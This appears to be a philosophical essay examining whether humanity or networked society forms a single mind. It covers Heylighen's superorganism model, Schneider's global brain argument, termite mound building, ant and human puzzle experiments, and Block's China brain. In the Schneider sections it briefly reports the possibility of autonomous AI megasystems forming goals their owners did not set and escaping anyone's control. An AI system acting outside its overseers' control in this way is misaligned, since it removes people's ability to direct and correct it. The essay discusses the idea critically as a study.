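A house passes Spencer's test of permanent relations, as a nation does. *The Global Superorganism* (Heylighen, 2007) uses a stricter test from the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela. A system is autopoietic, or self-producing, if its parts form a network of processes that keeps making more of those parts. A living cell does this with its molecules. A house fails this test because it doesn't produce its own bricks, but a society passes because its people and tools together produce new people and tools.

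Heylighen thinks that only global society properly passes this test of self-production, because countries and companies depend on goods, people and knowledge from outside. Even global society is self-producing only to a degree, since it burns fuel made from plants that died millions of years ago. Unlike List's account, this test gives a defender of step 2 a reason to treat humanity as one system, instead of treating each state as one. But self-production is not enough to make a system superintelligent, because bacteria are self-producing too.

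Heylighen uses the idea of control to connect living with thinking. He borrows a theory from William Powers in which an organism perceives its situation, compares it with a preferred state, acts to reduce the difference, and then perceives the result. When a person gets too hot, for example, sweating brings the body back towards 36.5 degrees. The loop works best if small deviations set off strong corrections, because the organism can then stop a disturbance before it grows.

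Such a loop can work without a separate controller, though the result looks much as if someone were in charge. Heylighen's main example is the market. If a flood closes a large copper mine, the price of copper rises. Other mines dig more because it pays better, some builders switch to other materials, and the shortage eases. The price serves as perception, because it reflects the gap between supply and demand, and the extra digging is the action. Most of the people who respond don't need to know about the flood.

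The rest of Heylighen's model matches the ways society handles information to the functions of a nervous system. Reporters and researchers act as its senses. Experts, politicians and public opinion interpret what comes in, and communication media transmit it. Science and social learning form new associations, while libraries and schools serve as memory. Governments, markets and voters make decisions, and executives carry them out. Computer networks take over more and more of this work, and Heylighen expected them to become a global brain.

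In the brain, cells that are active in quick succession become more strongly connected. Heylighen proposed that the web could learn in the same way, by strengthening the link between two pages whenever many readers visited one soon after the other. A program could then start from several ideas and follow the strongest links to related ones. Heylighen and Johan Bollen built a small prototype of this, with modest results. Activating "building", "work" and "paper" brought up "office".

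The list of functions is weaker evidence that the world is one thinker than it looks, because ancient Egypt could meet it too, with its scribes, messengers, archives, priests who interpreted signs, and a pharaoh who made decisions. The functions are now more tightly connected, which Heylighen describes as a loss of friction. A poor harvest in one country can now affect production in a second, the stock market in a third and jobs in a fourth, whereas the effects once died out before they reached the border. Less friction helps markets correct shortages, but it also helps computer viruses and financial panics spread. Tighter connections can therefore make the world easier to disturb without making it any better at thinking.

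Heylighen is cautious about his model. He compares humanity less to an ant colony than to a sponge or a slime mould, whose cells can also survive separately. He says it matters less whether society is strictly a superorganism than how far it helps to treat it as one. He concedes that a weaker theory could probably explain most of the trends he describes, but he thinks the organism model yields more specific predictions. These include a computer immune system and automated tunnels delivering goods to people's basements, though such tunnels have not replaced delivery vans.

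### Adapting without thinking

An economy might adapt to floods and shortages without thinking, just as a thermostat runs a feedback loop and few people would credit it with thoughts. The market does much more, since it helps to coordinate more activities than any planner could follow. It seems fair to call this collective intelligence, though of a narrow kind. When grain prices rise before a bad harvest, it is because traders have foreseen it. The market combines their forecasts, but it can't apply what it has "learned" to a new kind of problem, as a trader could by leaving to study medicine.

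Demand is also an odd thing to call the system's goal. Heylighen says that it emerges from the collective desire of all consumers, but a desire counts in a market only when money backs it. A starving person with no money adds nothing to the demand for bread. Demand is closer to a weighted sum of many people's purchases than to something that anyone, including humanity, is trying to achieve.

Heylighen could reply that the market is only one part of the nervous system. He accepts that markets produce speculative bubbles and ignore pollution, and he gives governments the job of correcting these failures with taxes, subsidies and rules. This makes the whole system more flexible than a market alone. But when a government works out that a factory is poisoning a river and changes the law, the thinking happens mainly among its scientists and officials. We can explain the episode as the work of thinkers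 who influence one another, without also treating the world as a thinker.

### Rivals without a common goal

Step 2 is harder to accept because rival states and firms often work against each other. Heylighen replies that a country that cuts itself off loses trade, technology and knowledge, and that these growing losses push it to rejoin. If the world splits into two blocs, one will probably grow faster, and as the gap widens the slower one will open up to copy it. He thinks the Cold War showed this. He also argues that communication leads people to settle on the same standards, as they did with video cassettes, and that cultures already agree on basic values such as health, safety, knowledge and friendship.

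The last of these replies is the weakest, because shared values don't always prevent conflict. Two countries that both value safety may arm against each other for that reason, and two dogs that want the same bone may fight over it. The Cold War also doesn't show that a divided world must reunite, since it is a single case. Even if the slower bloc always gives way eventually, the world could remain two systems for decades.

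A better reply is that one system can contain conflict. Networks in a person's brain compete, for instance when anger and deliberation favour different actions. The test is whether the conflict ends in a common result. Two competing impulses to move the same arm end in one movement, because only one can win at a given moment. Rival copper dealers, like bidders at an auction, arrive at roughly one price, so in this respect they belong to one system. Two states in a border dispute may produce no common result except a war, and even then each side plans its own moves. Humanity is therefore much more unified in pricing copper than in drawing borders. Step 3 requires it to be unified across nearly all the fields in which it is supposed to be superintelligent.

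### What selected the internet?

Natural selection shaped brains over hundreds of millions of years, and animals that processed information badly tended to leave fewer descendants. Nothing comparable has shaped the internet as a whole. There is only one, so it cannot compete with others and pass on its design. Its size does not make up for this, because most ways of connecting billions of parts would not produce a thinker. A cup of tea does not think, although it has more moving molecules than a supercomputer could track.

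Heylighen answers that the parts of a network select one another. Each business or institution takes in what others supply and produces what others need. If a company can get its news by email for less than it pays for printed reports, it stops using both the printer and the courier. If winemakers throw away grape seeds, someone may find a use for them and start a new trade. As the parts adapt to one another, the whole becomes more efficient, even though it has no rivals.

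This is a real form of selection, but it selects for usefulness to paying customers, which can sometimes work against solving problems. In *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, the philosopher Susan Schneider (2024) describes how social media companies profit by showing people emotional material to keep them on their platforms. She argues that this encourages learning by emotion at the expense of deliberation and confirms what people already believe. A network may become very good at holding attention while the people in it become worse at reasoning together.

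Engineers can also do the shaping that natural selection did not. They adjust a language model during training until its outputs improve, and companies then connect it to search engines, maps and email. The objection that no selection took place is therefore strong against a mind arising unplanned in the cables, but much weaker against a system that a company has deliberately built and linked together. Schneider's argument begins with deliberately built systems.

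### Schneider's Global Brain Argument

In lectures at the University of Lisbon in June 2024, Schneider argued from four premises that people who are "wired in" become part of a global brain.

1. AI keeps improving until there are one or more "hyperintelligent" systems.
2. At least one of these is a global brain. It has an integrated presence across the internet, adapts as a complex system, and includes or cooperates with leading apps and search engines.
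3. People become "dynamical nodes", or d-nodes, in this system, meaning that they both send information to it and receive information from it.
4. If the first three premises are true, these people are part of a global brain.

The word "hyperintelligent" covers both superintelligent systems and what Schneider calls savant systems, which far exceed people in some respects but have failings that most adults don't have. A language model, for example, can write a ten-page paper in seconds but may invent some of the facts. Since such models exist, Schneider accepts the first premise as already true. Her conclusion could therefore be true even if no superintelligence existed, so it cannot establish step 3.

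In Schneider's working definition, a global brain has five features. It is a complex adaptive system, which means that its parts learn, control is at least partly spread among them, and the whole can organise itself and behave in unexpected ways. It draws on a significant amount of the internet's content. It has many of the kinds of abilities a human brain has, such as attention, memory, prediction and face recognition. It includes nodes, which may be data centres, cameras, positioning systems or human users. Either an organisation controls it, or it forms goals and acts on them by itself.

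Schneider calls a global brain "leashed in" if it is controlled and autonomous if it is not. An autonomous global brain might develop goals that its owners did not give it, and they might find its behaviour too complicated to predict. Schneider uses "agential" here as writers on AI safety and cybersecurity do, for systems that can act without continuous human oversight. She does not require beliefs or desires, so an autonomous global brain need not be an agent in List's sense. She also does not claim that it would have feelings, consciousness or self-awareness.

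Control is much of what makes the system one thing. Economies, flocks of birds and ecosystems are also complex adaptive systems, but none of them has an owner, and probably none sets goals. A leashed-in global brain gets its unity partly from the organisation that runs it, much as a firm does. Schneider's example is Alphabet, whose search engine handled about 92% of all searches by her figures. Its email, maps, documents and translation services share data and models, adjust to one another in real time, and are subject to central decisions. Alphabet is therefore far more unified than humanity, and List would readily recognise it as a group agent.

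Schneider adds that parts lose some freedom when they join a larger whole, an effect she calls dissolvence. A cell in an animal can do fewer things than a cell living alone, but the animal processes information more efficiently. Something similar happens to an office worker who has to use Google Docs to get any work done because colleagues edit everything there. Heylighen is more optimistic about integration. He compares its rules to a traffic code, which stops people from driving on whichever side they like but lets them travel much further in safety. Both descriptions can be true of the same system, but neither is enough to tell whether the worker has become part of a larger thinking system or is only a customer with few alternatives.

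### When a user is a part

Schneider also accepts the third premise. Phones, watches and social media accounts already send data about people to companies, whose algorithms use the data to change what those people see. She contrasts this two-way exchange with a humidity detector or a fixed camera on a beach, which sends data but receives none. Her argument does not depend on brain implants, though they might one day connect people more closely.

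Two-way exchange is common, though, and often doesn't turn two things into one thinker. A gambler and a slot machine respond to each other for hours. A gardener feeds the birds, the birds learn when to come, and the gardener buys more seed. If this were enough, nearly everyone would be part of many larger minds, and we would learn very little from the fourth premise. Schneider requires slightly more, that a node either supply sensory information or compute something for the system, but the gambler also supplies information by pressing buttons.

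One test of whether people are part of a system is what happens when they leave. If everyone stopped using a chatbot tonight, the model could still answer questions tomorrow. A search engine would keep its index, though its results would slowly become outdated without new pages and clicks. A social network would have only old posts to show, and no users whose reactions could sort them. Users are therefore much better candidates for being parts of a social network than of a chatbot's language model. Schneider groups all of these systems together as ways of being wired in.

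Schneider's own view of extended cognition makes the fourth premise harder to defend. Extended cognition is the idea that a device outside the head, such as a notebook someone relies on to remember things, can be part of that person's thinking. Critics object that notebooks and laptops are too loosely connected to the brain. She is inclined to agree about laptops, although she thinks a well-integrated brain implant would qualify. Yet she holds that someone using a laptop can be part of a global brain, even though that same connection is apparently too weak to make the laptop part of the person's mind.

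This is consistent because dependence can run mostly one way. A platform may be useless without its users even though each user could think perfectly well without it. It also depends on them only collectively, since it would barely change if any one of them left. The best case for the fourth premise is therefore that a population of users forms part of the system. Whether each user is a part in any interesting sense depends on what that person contributes, and someone who checks the weather once a day contributes very little.

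### One global brain or several

Even if all four premises are true, they do not make humanity a single system. Schneider writes of "one or more" global brains and says she is not committed to the idea that the whole internet will become something like a hyperintelligence. Alphabet might have one global brain, a rival company another and a government a third. Someone who used all their services would then be a node in each of them. Quarrels between firms and states are a serious problem for Heylighen but a smaller one for Schneider, because each of her systems can have its own goals. But this means she defends a different claim from step 2, in which the thinking system is humanity together with its machines.

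She suggests that several systems could become one through what she calls megasystems, large networks of connected AI services. When services from competing companies interact, they might organise themselves into a hybrid megasystem that nobody designed and nobody has the authority to control. She warns of surprises to come, citing a simulated game of hide-and-seek run by OpenAI in which AI teams hoarded objects to gain an advantage over their opponents. The game shows that interacting AI systems can find strategies their programmers did not expect, but it does not support the idea that rivals merge into one agent, because the two teams remained opponents.

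Schneider finds the second premise hard to verify today. She describes the present internet as a hodgepodge of fairly unintegrated programs, but thinks an early global brain may already exist unnoticed. Parts of it could be secret, because governments may be combining data from public services with their own sensors and supercomputers in what she calls shadow megasystems. If the premise is not yet true and current trends continue, she expects it to become true within five to ten years. She finished the paper in January 2025, so that means some time between 2030 and 2035.

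It may be difficult to tell whether she was right. If secrecy prevents outsiders from checking the premise now, it may still do so in 2035. Greater integration among public services would be easier to observe, but it would fit a world of several large companies just as well as one with a global brain. Heylighen, by contrast, predicted in 2007 that within half a century the global superorganism would have a shape clear enough for everybody to recognise.

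## Termite mounds and what their builders do not know

Termites may not recognise the shape of the mounds they build, though people easily can. The biologist J. Scott Turner surveyed 303 mounds of the species *Macrotermes michaelseni* in northern Namibia. A typical one, according to *How the thermal environment shapes the structure of termite mounds*, is about 2.1 metres high and leans about 19 degrees to the north, where the sun warms it most. Tunnels take up about 18% of the mound. The workers that build it are blind and only a few millimetres long, and no termite supervises them.

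The termite mound is the best-known example of step 1, the claim that a group can have cognitive abilities that none of its members has. It is also convenient to test, because biologists can watch the termites and the mound they are building at the same time.

The colony lives in a nest about a metre below ground, and the mound above helps it to breathe. Writing in The Conversation, Turner describes how he injected puffs of propane and followed where the gas went. He found that gusts of wind stir the air in the mound and mix it with the stale air below, much as chest muscles do for our lungs. He was testing biologists' earlier view that heat from the nest drove air around the mound and kept the colony cool, and he found that the mound controls neither the temperature nor the humidity of the nest.

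### Building without a plan

Insects in a colony work as if they were alone, yet their combined activity looks coordinated, as Theraulaz and Bonabeau describe in *A Brief History of Stigmergy*. In 1959, the French entomologist Pierre-Paul Grassé proposed that termites are coordinated by the unfinished structure they are building. "The worker does not direct his work, but is guided by it," he wrote, in the translation given in Stigmergic Systems' *Introduction to stigmergy*. He called this stigmergy, from the Greek words for a goad and for work. More generally, stigmergy is coordination through traces left in a shared environment, where each trace prompts the next act.

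Suppose a termite drops a pellet of damp soil on a flat floor. The pellet makes that spot slightly different from the rest of the floor, so the next termite carrying soil is more likely to drop its pellet there too. The heap attracts more soil and grows into a pillar. No termite needs to remember its last pellet or know that the others exist.

It is less clear what about a pellet attracts the next one. For a long time the favoured answer was a "cement pheromone", a scent that termites were thought to add to the soil as they built. Facchini, Rathery and colleagues (2024), in *Substrate evaporation drives collective construction in termites*, tested whether termites could build without it. They gave each group of 50 workers and 5 soldiers a disc of damp clay with either two small pillars or a low wall in the middle, along with loose pellets heated to 100 degrees for an hour to remove any scent.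 They photographed the disc every 20 seconds for at least a day.

The termites picked up pellets all over the disc but dropped them mainly on the tips of the pillars and around the disc's edge. The tips were the highest and most sharply curved places, so the researchers used the wall to test which of these mattered. The wall was level along the top but curved most sharply at its two ends. In 7 of the 11 wall experiments, the termites concentrated their pellets at the ends, which suggests they were responding to curvature. But the edge of the disc was almost flat to a termite walking over it, so curvature alone did not explain why they built there.

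Water evaporates fastest from the tips, the ends and the edge. Facchini and colleagues checked this by setting up the same discs without termites and wetting the clay with a solution of sodium bicarbonate. As the water evaporated it left salt behind, and the salt built up in much the same places as the termites' pellets had. Termites dry out easily and are very sensitive to moisture, so a worker could plausibly follow a rule such as "drop the pellet where the soil is drying fastest". A pellet added to a tip makes the tip stick out further, which keeps it drying quickly and attracts more pellets.

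These experiments covered only the start of construction by one species in a dish, and Facchini and colleagues do not rule out that scents play some part. *Excavation and aggregation as organizing factors in de novo construction* reports that, in experiments with two species of *Macrotermes*, early building was organised mainly around the places where termites were digging. Biologists therefore agree more about stigmergy than about the cues behind it. This disagreement matters little for step 1, because a termite can sense all the proposed cues from where it stands, without knowing what the mound looks like.

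### How a colony seals a hole

Repair looks even more like the work of a mind than building does. If someone drills a hole in the side of a mound, Turner writes, a few termites turn up after about ten minutes and start on a mud wall, and more join them until a crowd is sealing the gap. The commotion draws in workers carrying dirt in their mouths, and they finish the patch within an hour or so, according to National Geographic's *Termite mound in Namibia*. Larger repairs can take longer than the six weeks a worker typically lives, so the termites that finish them may never have met the ones that began.

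Turner asks how blind termites find a hole far from the nest, and how they know when to stop repairing it. Moving air probably explains much of this. A hole lets gusts into the mound, and the disturbance reaches the nest and sets workers moving. They start building in many parts of the mound at once, including places that don't need repair, but they build most intensely near the hole, where the air is most disturbed. Once they have closed it, the gusts stop and building dies down. Over the following weeks, termites dismantle the rough edges left by this work and carry the soil outwards to the surface.

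The method is wasteful, but it can repair extensive damage. When researchers scraped away an entire mound with a mechanical digger but left the nest intact, the termites rebuilt the mound, including its leaning spire, within 90 days.

The colony keeps its mound in working shape and restores that shape after damage, over periods longer than any worker's life. A worker carries pellets and responds to moisture, moving air, edges and other termites. It need not represent the mound's height or lean, the purpose of the tunnels, or the size or even the existence of a hole. Nobody has confirmed by examining termite brains that these representations are absent, but simple local rules seem to account for much of the building without them.

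Some workers have more influence than others. Turner calls them "initiators" because they start building and prod idle nestmates into joining. But an initiator can start a wall without any idea of the finished mound.

### Clever ants and clever colonies

An insect colony can be clever partly because its individual members are. Feinerman and Korman (2017), in *Individual versus collective cognition in social insects*, distinguish two sources of a colony's cognition. A colony may amplify what one capable insect already knows, or interactions among its members may produce an ability that none of them has.

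An alarm is the clearest case of amplification. An ant that senses danger releases a scent, its neighbours react and release more, and soon much of the nest is on guard, although the colony has no more information about the danger than the first ant had. A foraging trail is similar because it follows the route the first successful ant took home, but in many species other ants strengthen it only if they also found the food worthwhile.

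House-hunting combines the judgements of several ants. Each scout assesses a possible nest by its volume, entrance size and darkness, and the colony moves once enough scouts favour the same site. This can make the colony more rational than its members. A scout that visits several nests may change its preference between two of them when it sees a third, worse one, a mistake that people also make. The colony tends to avoid this mistake because enough scouts often settle on a site before many of them have compared all three.

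Other cases depend much more on interaction. When longhorn crazy ants carrying a large piece of food run into an obstacle, the group starts to move sideways towards the obstacle's edge. Feinerman and Korman report that this requires no ant to notice the obstacle or change its behaviour. Fonio, Mersch and Feinerman (2025) found in *Ants engaged in cooperative food transport show anticipatory and nest-oriented clearing* that some ants of this species also clear small debris from the path ahead of the load. An ant can do this without knowing about the load, so the colony seems to prepare for something that the ant clearing the path does not foresee.

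A group's collective motion and its members' individual knowledge can also work together. In CORDIS's *Collective cognition in ants augmented by individual consciousness*, Feinerman explains that groups of ants moving food through a field of rocks would get stuck in dead ends if they relied only on their collective motion, but individual ants that know the way can pull them out.

Feinerman and Korman put nest building last on their list, as a high form of emergence, but they note that a solitary queen following the same kind of rules may also build a structure that she does not represent. If so, a colony might only do faster what one insect could do alone. Scents that fade with time may allow a group to build more complex structures than a single insect could, though this has not been established. Even without that effect, one worker could not live long enough to build a large mound or keep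 it in repair. But the builders' ignorance does not prove collective intelligence, because an insect working alone can be just as ignorant of what it is making.

Feinerman and Korman suspect that amplification is common because insects had capable brains long before they lived in colonies. Sharing one insect's solution was easy, whereas an arrangement of many insects that outperformed it would often have to be complicated and hard to evolve. If they are right, the same may be true of people, who are far more capable individually than insects. Much of a human group's apparent intelligence may come from a few members whose ideas the others have copied. Such copying is still useful, but it does less to support step 3 because it doesn't make the ideas deeper.

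### The same puzzle for ants and people

A group's intelligence is usually hard to compare with that of its members, because they face different problems. *Comparing cooperative geometric puzzle solving in ants versus humans* (Dreyer, Haluts and colleagues, 2025; published online in December 2024) uses a puzzle that can be given to both groups and individuals. The solvers had to move a T-shaped load through a rectangular space divided into three chambers, with a narrow slit between each chamber and the next. The load fits through only after an indirect series of turns, and the most obvious first move is wrong.

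The researchers built the puzzle in different sizes to suit ants and people, alone or in groups. Longhorn crazy ants tackled it alone, in groups of about 7 and in groups of about 80. The ants took the load for food and tried to drag it to their nest. People tackled it alone, in groups of six to nine and in groups of 26, according to Weizmann Institute's *Ants vs. Humans* (2024). Some human groups could talk freely. Others could not speak or gesture, and wore surgical masks and sunglasses to hide their expressions. They could communicate only by pulling on the load's handles, which measured each person's force.

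Giancotti, in *My Notes on: When Ants Are Smarter Than People*, gives the approximate success rates.

| Solvers | Result |
|---|---|
| One ant | Very few solved it at all |
| About 7 ants | About half the groups solved it eventually |
| About 80 ants | All the groups solved it, given enough tries |
| One person | About 60% solved it in under 13 attempts |
| People in groups, without speech or gestures | About 17% solved it in under 13 attempts |
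| People in groups, talking freely | About 75% solved it in under 13 attempts |

The large ant groups are good evidence for step 1, because they reliably solved a problem that hardly any single ant could solve. An ant that has just grabbed the load pulls towards the nest for about ten seconds, then goes along with the load's motion. In a large group, one newcomer barely changes the load's direction, so the load keeps going and slides along a wall until it reaches an opening. In a small group, the load wobbles and gets stuck. Dreyer and colleagues call the steadier motion a short-term memory, because the load's direction preserves the effect of earlier pulls even though no ant remembers them. A computer simulation using these rules behaved much as the real ants did.

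People who could not talk did worse in groups than alone. The first few to pull effectively chose the move by majority vote, and everyone else quickly followed. Dreyer and colleagues suggest that people backed the move they expected others to choose, which was usually the obvious one. Under Condorcet's theorem, a majority vote is less reliable than a single voter when each voter is more likely to be wrong than right, and the puzzle had given most of these voters the same wrong idea.

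Groups that could talk regained most of the lost performance, but their discussions were long. They succeeded slightly more often than individuals, but overall they did about as well as their average member and worse than their best one, according to the Weizmann Institute's *Collective problem solving ants vs. humans*. They apparently could not tell which member to follow. Organisations have the same difficulty choosing between experts.

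People did better than ants on average, and only the best ant groups beat the worst human solvers, so the headline that ants beat people is mostly wrong. Feinerman said in Nautilus' *The Collective Power of Ants* that one person solves the puzzle more easily than a large group of ants. The ants had more to gain from cooperating partly because they did so poorly alone.

The puzzle was also a poor test of what makes human groups powerful. The groups could not divide the work among specialists, because there was only one load to move. As Giancotti points out, they also had no pen and paper, computers, geometry books or days to think. The experiment shows that connecting people does not by itself make them cleverer, and that silent agreement can make them much less clever. It provides little evidence about how a well-equipped engineering team would perform.

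### Dennett's mound and Gaudí's church

The philosopher Daniel Dennett liked to compare a termite mound with Antoni Gaudí's church in Barcelona, the Sagrada Família, which has a strikingly similar outline. In an interview excerpted in Genetic Literacy Project's *Evolution of the mind* (2017), he said that the church was the top-down work of "a charismatic boss who thought it out in advance". The mound had no such boss, and Dennett described what termites have as "competence without comprehension", which The Economist's *How humans became intelligent* calls one of his key slogans. On his account, natural selection also produces excellent designs without understanding them.

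The comparison is a useful warning against judging how much builders understand by what they build. An efficient economy or a sophisticated network does not show that anyone, or anything, understood the whole. The whole could still be intelligent without a planner.

The church was less the work of one man than Dennett's contrast suggests. Gaudí died in 1926 with most of it unbuilt, and other architects continued it using surviving drawings and models. A mason could cut a stone correctly without understanding the vault it would support. In this respect he resembles a termite, but unlike a termite, he could look at the model or ask the architect what the stone was for.

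The mound therefore supports only step 1. It shows that a group can be competent at something its members do not understand at all, but not that the group has general intelligence. Turner has fooled termites into moving pieces of coloured polystyrene as if they were grains of sand, and has seen swarms gather in tight clusters that ignore everything around them. Different species respond more strongly to different cues, so one builds tall spires while another builds low cones. As far as anyone knows, a colony of cone-builders can't study a spire and decide to try one. Changing the design takes evolution, which is far slower than an architect revising a plan.

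Termites also cannot form a theory, such as that the mound works as a lung, and test it by injecting propane. People can, but it is a separate question whether this ability would let them perceive the thinking of something they belonged to. Douglas Hofstadter imagined an ant colony that holds conversations while its ants understand nothing, but no known colony does anything similar.

Turner attributes more to termites than most biologists do. After watching them groom one another and wait their turn to be groomed, he came to think that they have wants and are not little robots, and that individually and collectively they have "something like a soul". The grooming may be evidence that a termite wants something, but not that the colony does, still less that the colony has experiences. The colony's skill at repairs would be just as real without wants or experiences.

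### Can separate members share a memory?

In *Can Social Insects Have a Civilization?* (2015), the science writer Michael Chorost gives a reason to think that no insect colony could become highly intelligent, however large it grew. He argues that language and planning need a large long-term memory that is stable yet easy to change. A brain stores such a memory in the connections between its cells. Insects in a colony are physically separate and have no such connections. Their scent trails serve as a memory of where food is, but only until the scent evaporates.

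The mud of a termite mound lasts much longer than scent. Geologists dated four mounds in the Congo to between 680 and 2,200 years old, according to the Long Now Foundation's *2000 Year Old Termite Mounds Found in Central Africa*, and inferred that successive colonies can occupy the same mound for centuries. A mound is a lasting record of past work, and it guides later work. But it records little apart from its own shape, so a colony could not use it to note that the rains failed last year or to keep a list of words.

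Chorost suggests a way around the problem. On another planet, larvae packed into a honeycomb might push their antennae and feet through the walls, touch their neighbours and gradually evolve into a colony-sized brain. He admits that this is a just-so story, and it works only if the insects are connected, so it does not contradict his claim about separate ones. A reader of the essay objected that failing to imagine a mechanism does not prove that none exists. That is a fair reply to a claim about every possible insect in the universe, but it gives no reason to think termites on Earth have a memory that nobody has found.

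Human beings are a better counterexample. We are as physically separate as termites, yet we have language and civilisation. One reason is that we each have a large memory and can pool what we remember. *Collective route memories emerge through differential forgetting of navigational information* cites experiments in which people working together recalled more than individuals did. The other reason is writing, which meets both of Chorost's conditions because a sentence can survive for a thousand years and someone can still correct it at any time.

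Writing also makes stigmergy far more powerful. In *Stigmergy*, Heylighen presents Grassé's idea as a general way to coordinate without a central controller. In a passage quoted by the P2P Foundation, he compares the environment to a "collective mental map" that stores information and directs later work to where it will be most effective. A half-finished encyclopaedia entry can prompt a stranger to complete it, much as a half-built pillar prompts a termite to add another pellet. But the entry can be about anything, and its first author can leave a note explaining what is missing and why.

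Computers go further because they can work on what they store. A hospital's system can compare two prescriptions from doctors who have never met, detect that the drugs are dangerous together and alert a pharmacist. Neither doctor knew about the danger, and storing the prescriptions on paper would not have revealed it. Chorost's objection therefore fails for people with books and computers, even if it holds for termites. Still, a shared memory does not make its users a single thinker, since rival companies can consult the same library and use what they learn against each other.

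## Neurons, brains and the question of a conscious nation

A neuron receives signals from other neurons and, when enough of them arrive close together, sends a signal of its own. It cannot understand a book, but the brain it belongs to may follow the plot, notice a contradiction and come to dislike the author. People might be to a larger mind what neurons are to a person, each doing a small job without understanding what all the jobs together produce.

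The brain analogy has one great advantage over the termite mound, because a brain has general intelligence. The brain shows that a mind can consist of parts that have no knowledge of it. Whether a networked society could be such a mind depends on how closely it resembles a brain.

### Comparing a brain with a networked society

In *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious* (2014), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel gives round figures for the human brain: about 100 billion neurons, averaging a thousand connections each and firing at most once every few milliseconds. In a Times Higher Education article written when the internet was 37 years old, the neuroscientist Terry Sejnowski compared the internet with the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. He put the chance of a direct connection between any two neurons in the cortex at less than one in a million. The rough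 figures for humanity below assume that each person is in touch with a thousand others.

| | Human brain | Networked humanity |
|---|---|---|
| Units | About 100 billion neurons | About 8 billion people |
| Direct links per unit | About 1,000 | About 1,000 (assumed) |
| Chance that two units have a direct link | Less than one in a million | About one in 8 million |
| Fastest exchange between units | A few milliseconds | About a second |
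| What one unit can do alone | Very little | Speak, plan and solve problems |

The cortex and the internet are both sparse networks that make up for it with hubs. In the cortex, signals pass through intermediate areas on their way to distant ones, and long-range connections take up almost half the volume. The internet also sends packets of data through hubs, and it changes their routes as conditions change. Sejnowski suggested that it might be evolving a structure somewhat like the brain's, and he thought its total communication capacity was approaching that of the cortex. He also pointed out that, unlike the brain, the internet answered only the questions people thought to ask it.

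The people of a single country may already exchange as much information as the neurons in a brain. Schwitzgebel notes that a human eye has about 100 million light-sensitive cells, and that Americans spend most of their time looking at surroundings that other people have shaped. If 1/300 of this stimulation counts as communication, the 300 million people in the United States have 300 million × 100 million ÷ 300 = 100 trillion visual connections, as many connections as there are in one brain.

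This figure is less impressive than it looks, because the fraction 1/300 is a guess and neighbouring cells in the eye often respond to the same patch of wall. A million people watching one football match also receive a million copies of the same picture. Schwitzgebel's argument does not depend on an exact figure, because mice, if they are conscious, need fewer than 100 million neurons. He also accepts that a computer download would not be conscious however much data it moved, so how the exchange is organised must matter as well as how much is exchanged.

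The brain shows that the number of units explains little about consciousness. List (2015), in *What is it like to be a group agent?*, points out that the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, has more neurons than the cortex but does not seem to produce consciousness. One theory attributes this to the way the cortex combines information. Systems with many feedback loops tend to combine information more thoroughly than systems in which each layer only passes its results to the next. Societies contain both kinds of system, such as conversations, which have feedback, and television broadcasts, which run almost entirely one way.

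Brains and societies also learn differently. Connections between neurons change with the cells' activity, as links would in the web that Heylighen proposed, whereas people change their connections for reasons such as a better job or an insult. This makes a society flexible, but the changes serve the purposes of the people who make them and don't necessarily make the society better at solving problems.

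The most important difference, in the last row of the table, is that a brain's intelligence has to come from the arrangement of its neurons, because a neuron has hardly any intelligence of its own. When a society does something clever, the cleverness may come from how its members are arranged or from the members themselves. The analogy therefore shows that intelligence can arise from arrangement alone, but it doesn't show that a large part of a society's intelligence arises that way.

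### Block's nation of homunculi

Even a society that closely resembles a brain might have no experiences. List distinguishes experience from awareness, which is having information and being able to use it. He thinks groups literally have awareness, as when a police force is aware of a suspect. His university even has something like sleep during vacations, when its offices close, its email servers send automatic replies, and only an emergency such as a scandal wakes it up. But he thinks that groups' awareness leaves open whether they feel anything.

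Functionalists think that the right organisation is enough for a mind. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes functionalism as the view that mental states are identified by what they do rather than what they are made of. A mousetrap can be made of wood or steel, and on this view pain is likewise whatever plays the role of pain. The rival identity theory holds that each type of mental state is a particular type of neural state. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that seems to imply that creatures with brains unlike ours could not share our sensations, however similar their behaviour and internal organisation. Functionalism avoids this implication, but it also allows for minds made up of people.

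The philosopher Ned Block (1978), in *The China Brain*, thought functionalism attributed minds to too many things. He imagined a body that looks human but has a hollow head full of tiny men. Lights in the head show what the sense organs detect, and buttons work the muscles. The men follow a machine table, a list of rules that gives a real person's response to every input in every state. A card on the wall shows the current state. One man's job might be to wait until the card reads "G" and a certain light comes on, then press a certain button and change the card to "M". Each man needs very little intelligence, but together they make the body behave exactly as the real person would.

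Block then replaced the tiny men with the people of China, who numbered about a billion. Each person has a two-way radio, satellites display the system's current state to everyone, and the country runs the artificial body for an hour. If functionalism is true, this system has the same mental states as the person it copies. Stepping on the body's foot would then cause the system a pain that no citizen of China felt. Block found this hard to believe and concluded that functionalists needed to give him a good reason to believe their theory.

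One objection is that the system would be too slow to have a mind. Block replied that we might one day meet intelligent beings who looked almost motionless until we sped up a film of them, and who could understand us only by slowing down films of us. Another objection is that a lump of grey tissue seems no more likely to have feelings than a billion people with radios. Block agreed, but said we know brains can have feelings because we have both. We have no such knowledge about the Chinese system. Its screams are not good evidence of pain either, because its designers built it to imitate someone who screams.

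Paul and Patricia Churchland objected to the size of the crowd. *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument* (Sayan, 1987) reports their calculation that representing the complexity of a mind would take at least 10 to the power of 30,000,000 homunculi. Nobody can picture such a crowd, so intuitions about what it would feel shouldn't be trusted. But the number is so large because Block gave each person a rule from the table, which has one for every combination of state and input. If each person imitated a neuron instead, 100 billion people would be enough. That is about twelve times the world's population, which is impractical but not hard to imagine.

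People may also disagree with Block's intuition. List cites an experiment by Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz, whose participants attributed intentions to groups much more readily than feelings. A later study by Bryce Huebner and colleagues suggested that this reluctance to attribute feelings to groups depends partly on culture. Even if Block is right, his argument shows only that carrying out a brain's functions does not guarantee experience, not that a nation could never be conscious.

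### Schwitzgebel's conditional

Block's example requires a billion people to abandon their normal lives for an hour, but Schwitzgebel asks whether a real country is conscious while its people go about their usual business. He assumes materialism, the view that people are conscious because the matter they are made of is organised in the right way. His argument can be set out in five premises.

1. Rabbits are conscious.
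2. Aliens that behaved much as we do would also be conscious, even if their bodies worked very differently.
3. Some of these aliens could have bodies whose parts were not joined together, so a conscious being can be spread out in space.
4. If rabbits and spread-out aliens can be conscious, so can a spread-out being that is no cleverer than a rabbit.
5. The United States is such a being, and it has the features that materialists usually regard as signs of consciousness.

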